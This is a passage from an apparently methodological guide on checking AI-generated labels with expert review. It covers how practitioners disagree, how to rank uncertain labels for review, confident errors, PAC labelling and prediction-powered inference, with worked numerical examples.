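The recall figure is probably too high, though, because reviewers in an open review tend to overlook missing labels. Having the clinicians tag some of the reasoning from scratch would have shown how many they overlooked.

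### Reasons that a lawyer could not use

Practitioners can also judge whether a model's reasons would persuade anyone in their profession. Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text of a case whether the human rights court had found a violation. They then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages that seemed to matter most to each prediction. For 10 cases, a legal expert read only these passages and judged whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one.

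The passages failed both tests in nine cases for ISR and seven for MaRC. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. MaRC still did well on automatic measures of faithfulness, which track how the model's prediction changes when it receives only the extracted passages or only the rest of the text. It scored 0.61 and 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for passages chosen at random. The passages influenced the model, but a lawyer could not have used them to justify the outcome.

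This is good evidence against these two techniques, but weak evidence about the justifications that large language models write, which are usually fluent whether or not the item supports them. The verdicts also came from one person. In an earlier pilot, several experts judged individual passages from five cases, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but usable with more than two people), was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. Another lawyer might therefore have judged some of the 10 cases differently. Each decision in the training phase took an expert about an hour, which helps explain why the main study was so small.

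### Why practitioners disagree

Practitioners may disagree because they lack information or have different standards. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found strong signs of missing information in a benchmark of medical chatbot answers. It analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a specific written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but differences in their strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels.

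Physicians disagreed much more often when the patient's question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts (28.0%) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). The disagreement rate was only 13.4% when the medical evidence was uncertain, so physicians could apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle an open medical question. Supplying the missing facts would probably prevent some disagreements, but these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians grading inconsistently, which can't be measured because no physician graded the same case twice.

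Personal standards mattered far more in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their use of eight five-point scales, then rated 360 chatbot replies to messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

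Raters agreed least on whether a reply was clear about the limits of what an AI system can do. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

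Jafari and colleagues argue that such disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve them. That seems too pessimistic about the labels. A codebook could have separate questions for whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, and A and C would probably agree on both answers. They would still disagree about whether a reply that suggests professional help without saying it comes from an AI is good enough, and whoever is responsible for the codebook has to decide. The HealthBench physicians answered narrower questions, like the two above, which may be why their personal standards mattered so little.

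The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies to people with suicidal thoughts than about replies concerning ADHD. Their ratings differed from the average by 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for ADHD. The difference is modest, but it means the labels were less reliable where mistakes could do the most harm.

### Does expertise protect against the model's influence?

Experience seems to reduce a model's influence on medical image readers, but doesn't always remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight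 MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI system made inexperienced readers much less likely to rate a scan as normal, but didn't change how many scans very experienced readers rated as normal. That study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that anyone is immune.

How much reviewers rely on AI advice may also depend on the task and their profession. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The same article cites a study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

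*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, but left open whether specialists would be influenced less. Until someone tests this, researchers shouldn't assume that practitioners who see the model's label before approving it are judging independently.

### What a practitioner review needs

The safest design is a blind review in which the practitioners work independently of one another. Researchers can then find missing labels without asking about them, by looking for labels that the practitioners assigned and the model did not. If only an open review is feasible, the practitioners need the full source and an explicit way to report missing labels. A comment field is useful in either design, because practitioners may notice a problem that the codebook has no category for. Sankar and colleagues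 updated their definitions when the clinicians came across such cases.

One practitioner is not enough, because practitioners apply different standards. If Jafari and colleagues had hired only psychiatrist C, 92% of the replies would have scored 2 for being clear about an AI system's limits, but if they had hired only A, almost every reply would have scored at least 3. With two practitioners, researchers can see that standards differ but not which practitioner is unusual. The HealthBench data has this limitation because 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. With three, researchers can see a majority and run the Alternative Annotator Test.

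Researchers should also keep each practitioner's original label after any discussion. If A scores a reply 4 and C scores it 2, the average is the same as if both had scored it 3, even though they disagree. While developing the codebook, Sankar and colleagues averaged the severity scores in the few cases where their clinicians could not agree. This is reasonable for a summary, but it hides the disagreement unless the separate scores remain available.

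Recording why practitioners disagreed can help resolve disputes, since some may need more context and others a clearer definition. Researchers can report the model's results separately for items that remain disputed, because a model label that differs from the majority's may still match one practitioner's.

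## Which labels should people review first?

Reviewers find more errors per hour if they start with the labels most likely to be wrong. To find these, researchers give each label an *uncertainty score*, which is meant to be higher when the label is more likely to be wrong. Reviewers then check the labels with the highest scores. Most of these scores come from the labelling model. They work fairly well when the model has low confidence in its label, but badly when it gives a wrong label with high confidence.

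### Signals from the labelling model

Some models report a probability for each label they could have given. Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, rank labels by the margin between the two likeliest ones. They rescale the probabilities of the permitted labels so that they add up to 1, and then subtract:

margin = p(likeliest label) − p(second likeliest label)

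Reviewers start with the items that have the smallest margin, which is the difference between the model's two highest label probabilities. If a model gives "relevant" a probability of 0.52 and "not relevant" 0.48, the margin is 0.04, so reviewers check that item before one with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10.

When there are only two possible labels, the item with the smallest margin between the top two probabilities always has the highest chance of error, but this may not hold with three or more. An item with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a margin of 0.01 and a 50% chance of error, while an item with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has a margin of 0.10 and a 60% chance of error. A reviewer who wants to correct as many labels as possible should start with the second item.

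Both calculations assume that the probabilities are accurate. Takehi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B judge whether documents were relevant to search topics, and its probabilities did not match how often people judged the documents relevant. Suppose the model gives some documents a 0.50 probability of being relevant, but people judge only 10% of them relevant. These documents have the smallest margins, yet labeling them all "not relevant" would be right for 90% of them. The documents whose labels are really in doubt might be those that the model gives a 0.90 probability.

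The LARA method learns to correct the probabilities during the review. It starts with the documents that have the smallest raw margins, uses the human labels to estimate the true probability that corresponds to each raw one, and recalculates the margins before choosing the next document. When the review budget runs out, it relabels the unreviewed documents using the corrected probabilities.

A test of LARA used TREC-8, a collection of 86,829 topic–document pairs for comparing 131 search systems. Each set of labels was scored on how closely its ranking of the systems matched the ranking from a full set of human labels, with 1 for a perfect match. The model's labels alone scored 0.788. When people labelled one pair in 64 (about 1,360), the score was 0.789 with random selection, 0.794 with plain margins and 0.882 with the best version of LARA, all using the same prompt.

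Plain margin ranking barely helped. LARA helped a lot, but much of its gain may come from relabelling the unreviewed documents rather than from choosing better ones to review. A different prompt raised the score of the model's labels almost as much, to 0.871, without any review.

When probabilities are unavailable, researchers can ask the model to state its confidence, for example from 0 to 100. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes two refinements. One system takes its scores from a second model that checks each label, and another trains a separate program to predict errors from stated confidence. That program could learn that a stated confidence of 90 is unreliable on a particular task.

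Researchers can also run the model several times and calculate a consistency score:

consistency = runs that give the most common label / all runs

In an early test of this idea, Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, ran GPT-4 at least five times on each text in 27 social science labelling tasks. About 85% of the labels were the same in every run, and these were 19.4% more accurate than the rest.

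Even so, most of the errors were probably among the consistent labels. GPT-4's average accuracy across the tasks was 86%. If it was equally accurate in the repeated runs, about 140 of every 1,000 labels were wrong, and roughly 100 of those were among the 850 that never changed. Reviewers who checked only the other 150 would find errors at about twice the rate of a random sample, but they would miss around 70% of all the errors.

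### Disagreement and the cost of an error

Disagreement with a second model is another sign that a label needs review, because when two models differ, at least one is usually wrong. This works best when the models make different mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong with the same answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But these questions were open-ended, with many possible wrong answers. If two models both get a yes-or-no label wrong, they always agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

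Where human labels already exist, researchers can look for items on which the model and the human disagree. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used such disagreements to choose new items to label while training a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Whenever the model misjudged a pair that people had labelled, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for language models to label. For pairs it judged correctly, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, for example four at a confidence of 0.60 and one at 0.90. This method can uncover many examples of a mistake, but only after a person has caught one.

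All these signals estimate how likely an error is, but some errors also matter more than others. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply them:

priority = chance of error × cost of error

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) gives suitable weights for clinical-trial documents, although it uses them for scoring and not for choosing what to review. A trial's primary objectives have a weight of 0.25 and its secondary objectives 0.02. If review priority is the weight multiplied by the chance of error, a primary objective with a 4% chance of error (priority 0.010) comes before a secondary objective with a 30% chance (priority 0.006).

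### How much review a good ranking saves

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a dataset improves when people review the suspicious labels first. FOLIO and MALLS pair English sentences with first-order logic formulas, which researchers use as reference labels. One MALLS sentence says that a vacation is relaxing if it has beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula reverses this to mean that every relaxing vacation has both.

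Two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. With the corrected formulas, Brunello and colleagues could test any review order by simulation. They had the model Gemma 4 31B judge each original formula as right, wrong or uncertain, and write a replacement unless it judged the formula right. A simulated reviewer then checked the unreadable outputs first, then the formulas judged uncertain, wrong and right, in that order, and corrected every error.

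| Starting labels and review order | FOLIO: share reviewed to reach 90% accuracy | MALLS: share reviewed to reach 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Gemma's own translations, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Original formulas with Gemma's corrections, ordered by verdict | 20% | 5% |

The last row overstates the benefit of the review order, because it starts from formulas that Gemma had already corrected. Reviewing 20% of the entries can raise accuracy by at most 20 points, so FOLIO must have been at least 70% correct before the simulated review began, up from 57.5%. By the same reasoning, MALLS must have been at least 85% correct, up from 58%. Gemma's corrections therefore account for at least 27 of the 32 points that MALLS needed to reach 90%.

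Reviewing labels in this order helped. About half of the formulas in each dataset got the verdict "right", and over 97% of these were correct. The much simpler rule of starting with the longest sentences or formulas worked far less well.

People had to review much more when weaker models checked the formulas. With GPT-4o-mini, they had to review 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS even with the best prompt. Across three models and all prompts, an average of 93.3% of the formulas that a model marked as correct were correct, but this includes a third dataset that had no wrong formulas. Without that dataset, the average is about 90%, so roughly one in ten of the formulas marked as correct was wrong and would have been reviewed last.

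Real reviewers would also do worse than the simulated reviewer, which never made a mistake. The two people who checked the datasets initially disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries when judging whether the original formula was correct. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the ranking on a small labelled sample before using it with a new model or dataset.

### Confident errors

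A *confident error* is a wrong label that the model gives with high confidence or repeats in every run. Its uncertainty score is low, so it never reaches the reviewers. In the Air Canada case, for example, a model that takes "Lack of capability or robustness" to cover any unreliable chatbot could choose that category every time, and so could a second model with the same codebook.

Tan and colleagues measured how well common signals detect such errors. For each question that a model got wrong, they generated 15 more answers and separated the errors that appeared every time from those that varied. They then scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

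| Signal | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's internal activity added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Variation among repeated answers could not reveal errors that never varied, and the other signals also got worse on these errors. Adding a second model recovered much of the loss, but this method needs access to the models' internal activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, which many labelling projects don't have.

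In the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A review queue based on consistency therefore catches a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

Reasoning before answering also makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the model Qwen3 on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off, eight times per question. Nothing else about the models changed, so any difference came from the reasoning. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On a science test with four options per question, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models right more often, so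 there were fewer errors to find, but asking a question repeatedly and comparing the answers became a worse way to find them.

A signal can even reverse its meaning when a model's settings change. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a high answer probability was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off, but of an error with reasoning on. With reasoning on, reviewers who started with the lowest probabilities would have checked the answers more likely to be correct first, and only a comparison with human labels could have revealed this.

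Models may also repeat an answer because of where it appears in a list. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. Changing the order of the labels between runs is an easy way to make a consistency score more informative. However, most of the evidence on confident errors comes from questions with known answers, so the effects may be larger or smaller when a model applies a codebook.

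### Reviewing only disagreements

Some projects send reviewers only the items on which two labellers differ. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), a study of distorted patterns of thinking, experts checked a sample of items on which the model's labels and the reference labels did not overlap. The sample included every such item with a rare label and at most 10 for each common label. The experts saw both labels in random order and did not know which came from the model. This fairly tests which label is better when the two differ, but it provides no evidence about the items on which they matched.

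Suppose a model and a human annotator label 1,000 items. They differ on 100 and make the same mistake on another 40. Experts then resolve all 100 disagreements correctly. The 40 shared errors remain among the other 900 items, and comparing the model's labels with the annotator's won't reveal them because the two match on all 900.

This kind of review also favours the model when researchers use the corrected labels to score it. The experts can change a reference label only where the model disagreed with it, so each change either raises the model's score or leaves it the same. Correcting the 40 shared errors as well would have lowered the score by four percentage points.

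In the second stage of their project, Liu and colleagues relied on agreement to check tens of millions of pairs without human reviewers. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the language models did not judge it again. They also filtered the pairs with a second reward model, trained only on labels that people had verified. A wrong label could still pass if both reward models made the same mistake. That may be acceptable for training data, where some errors do little harm, but not for a study that counts the items in each category.

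### Forty doubtful labels and 24 random ones

The clinical-trial study by Babaeipour and colleagues combined an uncertainty ranking with a random sample. The researchers needed reference labels for information in 23 trial protocols, such as a trial's objectives and its definition of a side effect. For each item, GPT-5 received three candidate answers with their sources hidden, one from a human annotator and two from other models. It then wrote a final answer, a justification and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

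Two experts divided the 40 answers with the lowest confidence between them and confirmed 35. Both also reviewed 24 answers picked at random from the rest and confirmed all of them. Babaeipour and colleagues estimate from this that their reference labels are about as accurate as fully manual double-blind annotation.

The samples are too small to support that estimate. Finding no errors in 24 answers is compatible with an error rate as high as about 12% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the benchmark questions. The random sample excluded the 40 answers with the lowest confidence, so this upper limit applies only to the others.

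The results are also weak evidence that low confidence scores help identify errors. All five errors were among the 40 low-confidence answers, and the other 24 answers had none. If the five errors had been scattered at random among all 64 answers, there would have been a 9% chance of all five landing in the low-confidence group.

The experts also seem to have known GPT-5's answers when they made their judgments. Babaeipour and colleagues write that the experts "confirmed the LLM's decision", and they describe hiding the sources of the candidate answers from GPT-5 but don't report blinding the experts. The experts may therefore have deferred to GPT-5 in some of the 59 confirmations. The 12% bound assumes that they would have noticed every error, so the true error rate could be higher.

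### A mixed queue

A better queue combines uncertain labels, costly labels and a *random audit sample*, which consists of items drawn by chance whatever the model's confidence in them. Suppose a team can review 300 of 10,000 labels. It could divide them as follows (methods that guarantee a maximum error rate set the numbers more formally):

| Part of the queue | How the team chooses the items | What the results can show |
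|---|---|---|
| 100 random items | By chance from all 10,000, before any ranking | The error rate of the whole collection, including confident errors |
| 150 uncertain items | Highest uncertainty scores among the rest | Which items the model finds hard, and where the codebook is unclear |
| 50 costly items | Highest chance of error multiplied by cost among the rest | Whether the labels with the worst consequences are right |

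Only the random items give an estimate of the error rate for the whole collection. If reviewers find 4 errors in the 100 random items, the estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 10%. If they find 30 errors in the 150 uncertain items, the 20% error rate applies only to those items, because the team chose them for being doubtful. The gap between 20% and 4% suggests that the ranking helps reviewers find errors.

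The team should also look up the uncertainty scores of the errors in the random sample. If several have low scores, the ranking is missing confident errors. The team can then search for similar items, as Liu and colleagues did, and check whether the codebook needs another rule.

A random sample of 100 will usually miss an error that affects only a few of the 10,000 labels, so reviewers should separately check the items where an error would do the most harm, including those that may be missing a serious label. If they check only the messages that the model labelled suicidal, they will find false alarms but none of the suicidal messages it missed.

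Reviewers should label the random items without seeing the model's labels, since deferring to them would make the estimated error rate too low. It also helps to shuffle the three parts together and not tell reviewers which part an item came from. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a study of how people review image labels, warns that reviewers tend to miss errors that nobody has flagged, and a reviewer who knows that an item came from the random sample may check it less carefully.

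## What can be guaranteed when only some labels are reviewed?

A partial review can support a claim about the labels, for example that at most 5% of them are wrong, or a claim about a rate, for example that between 21% and 27% of incidents involve false information. Neither claim follows from the other. Suppose a category applies to 100 of 10,000 items, and a model finds all 100 but wrongly adds another 100. Then 99% of the labels are right, but the count is double what it should be. If the model misses 1,000 members of a larger category and wrongly adds 1,000 others, the count is right but a fifth of the labels are wrong.

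People who use the labels one at a time, to train a model or search a database, need most of them to be right. This usually takes far more expert labels than estimating a rate accurately, which is enough for people who publish a percentage.

### A dataset with few wrong labels

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, describe a way to decide how many labels experts must check. Probably approximately correct (PAC) labelling works as follows:

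1. A model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. The researchers choose the largest share of wrong labels they will accept, ε, and the risk they will take of exceeding it, α.
3. Experts label a random pilot sample, drawn from all the items whatever their scores.
4. For each possible threshold, the researchers estimate what share of the whole dataset would be wrong if the model labelled every item up to that score and experts labelled the rest. They then calculate an upper bound on that share, which has a probability of at most α of being too low.
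5. They set the threshold at the lowest score whose upper bound exceeds ε.
6. Experts label every item at or above the threshold, and the model's labels stand for the items below it.

A toy dataset has 10,000 items, 2,000 at each of five possible scores. The researchers set both ε and α to 5%. Their pilot of 500 items happens to contain 100 with each score.

| Uncertainty score | Model errors among the 100 pilot items | Estimated error if the model labels everything up to this score | Upper bound |
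|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.4 | 14 | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 12.0% | 15% |

The pilot contains 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 errors with scores up to 0.3, so the estimate in the row for 0.3 is 10/500, or 2%. Errors with higher scores don't count because experts would correct them. The bound first exceeds 5% at a score of 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4. The estimate at that score is only 4.8%, but a pilot of 500 is too small to rule out a true figure above 5%.

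Experts label the 4,000 items with scores of 0.4 and 0.5, of which 200 were already in the pilot. With the rest of the pilot, that makes 4,300 expert labels, 57% fewer than a full review would need. About 190 wrong labels remain among the other items, well below the target's limit of 500.

The guarantee is:

P(share of wrong labels ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

Candès and colleagues treat the items and their correct labels as fixed, so the probability comes entirely from the random draw of the pilot. They assume nothing about how good the model is.

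To prove the guarantee, let u* be the lowest score at which the true error would exceed ε. Any threshold at or below u* is safe, because lowering the threshold only gives more items to the experts. The procedure can fail only by choosing a threshold above u*, which it does only if the bound at u* is ε or less. Since the true error at u* is more than ε, that bound would have to be too low, which happens with probability at most α. Calculating many bounds requires no correction, because only an error in the bound at u* can break the guarantee.

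With a poor uncertainty score, PAC labelling's guarantee still holds, but experts have to label more of the data. If 40 of the 60 errors in the toy pilot had a score of 0.1, the estimated error in the first row would be 8% and experts would have to label the whole dataset. Large numbers of confident errors therefore can't remain in the dataset, as they can when reviewers see only the most uncertain labels.

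A small number of errors can still remain, and the guarantee doesn't limit which categories they fall in. The 500 errors that the toy target allows could include every item in a category of 200, so a 5% guarantee could not support a count of zero like those in *Bench-2-CoP*.

### How many expert labels PAC labelling saves

Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text datasets that already had expert labels, using GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence. They compared it with the common practice of sending experts every item for which the model's uncertainty is at least 10%.

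| Task | Error with GPT-4o alone | PAC labelling: expert labels saved | PAC labelling: error | Fixed 10% cut-off: expert labels saved | Fixed 10% cut-off: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% | 18% | 3.0% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% | 63% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% | 50% | 7.1% |

Each error given for PAC labelling is the level that 95% of 1,000 repetitions stayed below, so the method met its 5% target on all three tasks. The fixed cut-off missed the target on two tasks. On the third, political bias, it met the target and saved slightly more expert labels than PAC labelling, but researchers could not have known this without expert labels. A stricter cut-off of 5% met the target on every task but saved only 3% of the expert labels for misinformation.

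These savings are modest. GPT-4o was more accurate on misinformation than on global warming but saved fewer expert labels, which suggests that the quality of the uncertainty score can matter more than the model's accuracy. When Candès and colleagues used the leaning of each article's source to adjust the scores for political bias, the saving rose from 14% to 17%.

A simpler upper bound based on the normal approximation saved two to four percentage points more, but the errors rose to between 5.2% and 5.9%. Researchers who need the guarantee to hold with a small pilot should use an exact bound.

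Using a second model helped much more. On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, but sending each article to one of the two saved 42%. Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose the model, using a small set of articles with expert labels. They trained it to consider more than accuracy, because a model that is always right but whose uncertainty is always high would save no expert labels. They trained new uncertainty scores at the same time, so some of the gain probably comes from better scores rather than from having two models.

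### Limiting errors among the accepted labels

PAC labelling limits errors as a share of the whole dataset, including the items that experts labelled. In the toy example, experts label 4,000 items and the model's labels are accepted for about 6,000. If all 500 permitted errors were among those 6,000, more than 8% of the accepted model labels would be wrong, which matters to anyone who plans to use only those labels.

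Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit the share of wrong labels among those that researchers accept without review. Experts label a random sample, and the researchers pick out the items that the model got wrong. For any cut-off on the uncertainty score, they can then estimate:

wrong labels accepted = unlabelled items × model's error rate × share of known mistakes below the cut-off

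Suppose there are 10,000 unlabelled items, the model is wrong on 20% of the sample, and 10% of those mistakes score below some cut-off. If the researchers accept every label below the cut-off, they would expect 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 200 of them to be wrong. If 4,000 items fall below the cut-off, that is about 5% of the accepted labels. The method uses the highest cut-off that keeps this share within the target, with small corrections for sample size and tied scores.

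The share of labels researchers can accept depends heavily on the model and the task. With a 10% target, they could accept 80% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to the MMLU exam questions, but only 21% of the answers that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave to medical exam questions.

The guarantee is weaker than PAC labelling's in one respect, because it holds on average over many repetitions and a project normally runs the procedure once. Huang and colleagues repeated it 1,000 times on MMLU with Qwen3-32B and a 10% target. With 1,000 expert labels, the share of wrong labels exceeded the target in 48% of runs, but stayed below 11.4% in 90% of them. With only 10 expert labels, 90% of runs stayed below 21.4%. A project that must not exceed its target should therefore choose a stricter target or use a method with a high-probability guarantee.

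The overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one category. In one test on MMLU, the method kept the error rate within its target overall, but not for questions about machine learning. Running the procedure separately for each subject fixed this, but each subject then needs its own expert labels.

### Newer methods with three labellers or changing data

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one of two methods from that year that extend these ideas. It sets two uncertainty thresholds instead of one. A cheap model labels the items with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. The guarantee has the same form as PAC labelling's.

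On a set of mathematics problems with a 5% error target, the method cut costs by 79%, compared with 71% for PAC labelling with the cheap model and 67% with the reasoning model. On a revised version of MMLU, it cut costs by 49.4%, barely more than the 49.0% for PAC labelling with the cheap model. These savings depend on the price of human work, which Zeng and colleagues assumed to equal the cost of generating 32,768 tokens. They also cover only the test items, leaving out the human labels used to set the thresholds.

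Both PAC labelling and the method of Huang and colleagues require the expert-labelled sample to represent the items that the model labels. A growing collection can stop meeting this requirement. If experts review a pilot sample of incident reports from 2024 and the model then labels reports from 2026, the newer reports may describe systems and harms that the pilot did not cover.

*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) addresses this problem for pathologists who label cells on microscope slides. For each new batch, a model lists the plausible types for every cell, and cells with at most one listed type can skip review. Experts then check a random 10% of the batch. If the correct type is missing from the lists too often, the method makes later lists longer, so fewer cells skip review.

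In tests with a 10% error target, the cumulative error rate stayed below the target, and up to 70% of cells did not need review. The guarantee holds even if batches differ, but it applies only to the long-run error rate. A single batch can have a much higher rate, especially just after the data change. Zhang and colleagues also provide a version that controls the error rate within each cell type, which protects rare types better than an overall limit.

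### An accurate rate from imperfect labels

A study that reports only a percentage can leave the wrong labels in place and correct the percentage. *Prediction-powered inference* does this by measuring the model's average error in a random sample and subtracting it from the model's result for the whole collection. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it from a method that survey statisticians call the difference estimator. For a yes-or-no label, the calculation is:

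estimated rate = model's rate over all items − (model's rate in the sample − experts' rate in the sample)

Suppose a model labels 3,000 of 10,000 items positive, a rate of 0.30. In a random sample of 500, the model labels 160 positive (0.32) and experts label 130 positive (0.26). The model's rate in the sample is 0.32 − 0.26 = 0.06 higher than the experts', so the estimated rate for all items is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24.

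The estimate is lower than the experts' 26%. The model labeled 32% of the sample positive, compared with 30% of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher share of positives than the collection does. Using the model's labels for all 10,000 items partly corrects for this difference.

The correction works even if the model is inaccurate, because a random sample shows how far off the model is on average. The model's accuracy affects only the width of the confidence interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues give this formula for a 95% interval:

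estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model − expert) / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

Here *n* is the number of items in the sample and *N* is the number in the collection. The formula treats the two sets as separate, but the overlap makes little difference in this example. Suppose the model and the experts disagree on 50 of the 500 items, with 40 that only the model marks positive and 10 that only the experts do. The corrected interval is then 24% ± 2.9 points. With the expert labels alone, the interval would be 26% ± 3.8 points, and the experts would have to label about 900 items to match the corrected interval's width.

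Researchers can use the same formula to plan a study. To get within ±2 points in this example, they would need about 1,160 expert labels, or about 1,850 if they ignored the model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for such calculations, and warns that treating the model's labels as correct leads researchers to plan samples that are too small.

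If the model disagrees with the experts often enough, using its labels makes the interval wider than ignoring them. In this example, that happens at about 93 disagreements out of 500. *PPI++* (2023) avoids most of this problem by giving the model's labels a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimated rate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate over all items − model's rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. In the example, a weight of about 0.7 gives the narrowest interval, 24.6% ± 2.6 points.

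Researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same expert labels, and with very few labels they may estimate it badly. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that the weighted method can then do worse than expert labels alone. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between the model's and the experts' labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. This threshold is 0.35 for 10 labels and 0.04 for 500. Yes-or-no labels aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the problem mostly affects tiny samples such as MIT's 10 incidents.

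The sample also has to be new to the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used for the correction. Revising the prompt using the sampled items, as MIT did with its 10 incidents, would therefore make the correction too small.

The formula can also fail for rare categories. If the model labels no question in a corpus as testing for evading oversight and the experts find none in their sample, every term in the formula is zero and the interval is 0% ± 0. The corpus could still contain such questions, so researchers should use the rule of three or an exact bound instead.

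### Checking uncertain items more often

With a uniform random sample, experts spend most of their time on easy items. They can learn more about the model's errors by checking uncertain items more often, as long as researchers weight each checked item correctly. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) divides each item's correction by the item's probability of being chosen for review. A reviewed item that had a 10% chance of being chosen therefore counts as 10 items.

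Suppose the model's confidence is low for 2,000 of the 10,000 items and high for the other 8,000. Experts check 300 of the low-confidence items and 200 of the high-confidence ones.

| Group | Chance of review | Items that each reviewed item stands for | Excess positives from the model in the sample | Excess positives in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 300/2,000 = 15% | 6.67 | 60 | 400 |
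| Confident | 200/8,000 = 2.5% | 40 | 5 | 200 |

The model overcounts positives by about 600, so the corrected rate is (3,000 − 600)/10,000 = 24%. Without the weights, the correction would be 65/500 = 13 points and the estimate 17%, because uncertain items make up 60% of the sample but only 20% of the collection.

For yes-or-no labels, an item's best chance of review is roughly proportional to the square root of its chance of error. An item with a 36% chance of error should be three times as likely to be reviewed as one with a 4% chance, not nine times. Every item needs some chance of review, because weighting can't make up for a group that nobody checks. A very small chance is also risky, because a single error in a label the model was confident about can count for hundreds of items and change the estimate substantially.

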